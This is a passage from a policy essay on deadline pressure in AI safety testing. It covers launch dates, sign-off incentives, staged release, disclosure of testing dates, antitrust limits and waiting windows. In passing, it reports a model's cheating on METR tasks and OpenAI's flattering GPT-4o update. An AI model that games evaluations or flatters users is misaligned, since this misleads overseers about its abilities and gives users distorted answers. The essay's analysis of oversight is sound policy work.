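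It should also fix the scoring method in advance. For example, if the threshold had been the ability to complete 100-hour tasks, the decision on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

A company that sets a threshold before it understands a model may choose badly. It should be able to correct the threshold, but only publicly and before it sees the test results.

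### Keeping the date open

Companies could also wait until after sign-off to announce a launch date. Much of the harm from missing a date is embarrassment, which a company can mostly avoid by not announcing the date early.

Waiting until a model is approved to announce its release date is among the easiest remedies, because a company can put software online within days of approving it. Business customers need some notice, but the company can give them an earliest release date to plan around without promising that the model will be ready then. If the company has already scheduled a launch event, it can prepare an older model that has passed its tests, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

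Secrecy does not remove every date, though. The December peak in drug approvals suggests that people hurry to meet dates that no rule imposes, and employees will know when a rival's conference is or when a funding round closes. If managers set a firm date and tell nobody outside the company, testers face much the same pressure, but outsiders can't see it.

Government reviews, such as the one of up to 30 days in the June 2026 executive order, can also create fixed dates. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the actual delay can be longer than 30 days, because a wider release typically follows a phase for trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that the review, though voluntary, may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage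 to its reputation and scrutiny over national security. A company that plans for exactly 30 days has in effect set a launch date before anyone has tested the model.

### Who signs off

Someone whose bonus or reputation depends on launching a model in May is poorly placed to decide whether it is ready. The EU code partly addresses this. A large company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility partly by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products, and by having a board committee or similar body oversee the process. The code also lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy company.

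It does not mention shares, which could matter more than job titles. A safety executive who owns stock worth millions has a personal interest in a smooth launch just before the company goes public. A company could instead pay a fixed cash salary to the people who sign off on safety, appoint them for a fixed term, and let only the board dismiss them, with its reasons published.

The evidence that independence protects reviewers from deadline pressure is mixed. FDA reviewers earn nothing from the drugs they approve, yet their approvals still cluster before deadlines. Removing the profit motive is therefore not enough if outsiders judge an agency by whether it meets its deadlines. The officials who held to the two-month vaccine rule in 2020 worked for an administration that wanted a faster result, so the character of officials evidently matters as well as the structure of the agency.

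A government body can also face pressure from the political calendar. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This gives political staff an easy way to ask for a quick answer before a summit or an election, though it isn't evidence that anybody has changed a test result.

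The center's independence will matter more if Congress gives the government the power to block unsafe models. Senate negotiators want to do this, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. It could therefore remove California's and New York's reporting rules while giving more power to officials who answer to the president.

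People who lose nothing by waiting may also wait too long, as the White House did with the silica rule. Giving them a deadline would bring back the pressure of a fixed date. Cohen and colleagues mention grace periods, one proposal from earlier research on formal deadlines. A short grace period lowers the penalty for finishing a few days late, so a reviewer with a specific doubt has less reason to approve on the last day. Approvals might bunch at the end of the grace period instead, so it would be better if reviewers could also extend it by publishing a reason.

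### Staged release and a second review

Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with rushed drug approvals, and admit that neither is perfect. One is to cap the number of drugs a regulator can approve in a month at twice the monthly average for the previous 11 months.

The cap would have changed little in the United States. In an average year it would have limited December to 15.44% of approvals, just above the actual 15.07%, so it would have restrained the FDA only in years with an unusually heavy December. In the pooled foreign figures, it would have postponed about a third of December's approvals. A cap makes even less sense for AI companies, which release a few major models a year and can rush any one of them.

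Their other idea, a "holding tank", is more promising. A drug approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would not go on sale immediately. Regulators would evaluate it again after that date, for example in early January. Nobody could then gain by meeting the date, so reviewers could weigh the evidence without that pressure.

An AI company could similarly show a model at its event and give access to a limited group, then open it to everyone only after a second review. The EU code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it as monitoring results come in. The June order also has a stage for trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

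A staged release, in which a small group uses the model first, produces new evidence about its safety. If 1,000 early users each have ten conversations a day for two weeks, they will have 140,000 conversations in total. A problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 75% chance of appearing at least once. But somebody still has to recognize the problem, and the small group that tried OpenAI's flattering update seemed to like it. If the early users are trusted partners, they are also the least likely to attempt the misuse that testers worry about.

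The second review can easily become a formality. If the company announces the date of the wider release along with the limited one, the reviewers face the same pressure two weeks later. The first reviewers may also be less careful because they expect someone to check their work. Using different people for the second review would help, since the original team would have to admit its own mistake if it found a problem it had missed.

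Staging doesn't work once a company has published a model's weights, so the second review of those models has to happen before anyone can download them. For other models, the main drawback of staging is that the chosen companies get an unfair head start on their competitors.

### Publishing the testing dates

The EU code requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources they gave internal and external testers. Those resources include time, so the office should learn how many days the testers had. The public may not learn this, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

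Even the regulator may not know before a launch how much time outside testers had. To speed up a launch, a company can delay its full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must submit an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but that report doesn't have to include the detailed account of the tests. The AI Office could therefore learn three weeks after a launch that the outside testers had only three days.

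A more useful disclosure would say when testers received the final version, when they started and finished, and what changed in the model afterwards. It would also say whether the testers asked for more time. Dates are better than a total number of testing days, because a company could inflate the total by counting from the first rough version or including days when the testers had no access.

There is a little evidence that publicity helps. OpenAI gave METR longer to test GPT-5 after the Financial Times reported on the company's short tests. But this is a single case, and OpenAI may have allowed more time simply because GPT-5 was a more important model.

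Publishing these dates costs almost nothing and reveals few secrets after a launch. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and publishing the dates fits that approach. The pace of change is also a good reason not to write 45 days into a statute yet. A year or two of published dates and a record of problems found after release would give legislators a much better basis for choosing a number.

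Governments could also be more open about their testing rules. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether government testers got the time they were supposed to have.

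### Shared rules among rivals

Two competing companies might both prefer that each test for 45 days rather than 7. But if one waits, the other can gain customers by launching early, so both may end up testing for 7 days. A shared 45-day testing window removes this incentive without changing who is ahead. If one finishes training on day 53 and the other on day 60, they launch on days 98 and 105, and the first keeps its one-week lead.

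Rivals who agree to hold back products look like a cartel. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that privately agreed to delay their models would be making a rather similar claim.

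AI companies would face much less antitrust risk if a government set the testing period than if they agreed on one themselves, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule. An independent standards body could also publish a recommended testing period and leave each company to decide whether to follow it. In either case, the rule should cover the length of testing and not the launch dates, so that rivals have no reason to exchange release plans. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements about safety testing.

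Competition law has a legitimate purpose here. A company whose model is already on the market benefits when every challenger has to wait another 45 days, so it might support a long window for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The case against making companies wait

Waiting keeps a useful product from people, and the invented example gives some idea of when that is worthwhile. The longer window delays the launch by 38 days and raises the chance of catching a serious flaw by 57 percentage points. If one model in ten has such a flaw, the window prevents one harmful release in about every 18 launches. For the delay to be worthwhile, the harm from that release would have to outweigh roughly 670 days of benefits from an ordinary release (38 × 17.6).

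That is a high bar for a routine update, especially if the company can withdraw a bad one within days, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. But only the improvement over the models people already have counts as a benefit, and it may be modest. The harm could easily be large enough if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or if the company is about to publish its weights. A window should therefore be longer for models with more dangerous abilities and short or absent for minor updates.

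The Trump administration has mostly opposed compulsory delay. The president withdrew an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House also denied overseeing AI models and said that doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The concern about speech applies more to officials judging what a model may say than to a rule about how long a company tests it.

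A minimum testing window can also become a formality. Testers might finish their standard checks in ten days and spend the other 35 waiting, or managers might treat the minimum as the normal time and resist requests for more. The FDA's record makes the second problem seem likely, since its staff apparently used all of the ten months their deadline allowed. Publishing how often testing goes beyond the minimum is one way to detect these problems. If a company released 20 models without ever extending testing, its testers were probably not free to ask for more time.

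A third problem is that a model can do harm before its release. In the invented case, the window would add 38 days in which only the company's own engineers use a model that might have a serious flaw. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But a company that releases a major model every nine weeks could start using a model internally and release it to the public between two summaries.

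The EU code deals better with risks before release, because it calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development and lets a company use a model only if the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's new review before staff can use a model serves the same purpose. A release window also needs a similar check earlier, because on its own it will mostly protect the public from models the company already uses internally.

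Finally, the rule may give an advantage to companies it does not cover. California's and New York's laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter said they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If an uncovered rival is less than 45 days behind the leader, a 45-day window lets it launch first. The public might then get a less carefully tested model sooner, contrary to the rule's purpose. If the rival is further behind, the leader can wait and still launch first.

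Moving abroad would not always let a company avoid a waiting period. New York's law covers developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a foreign company that wants customers there has to comply. A waiting period is much harder to enforce against a developer that has no business in New York and puts its model weights online for anyone to download.
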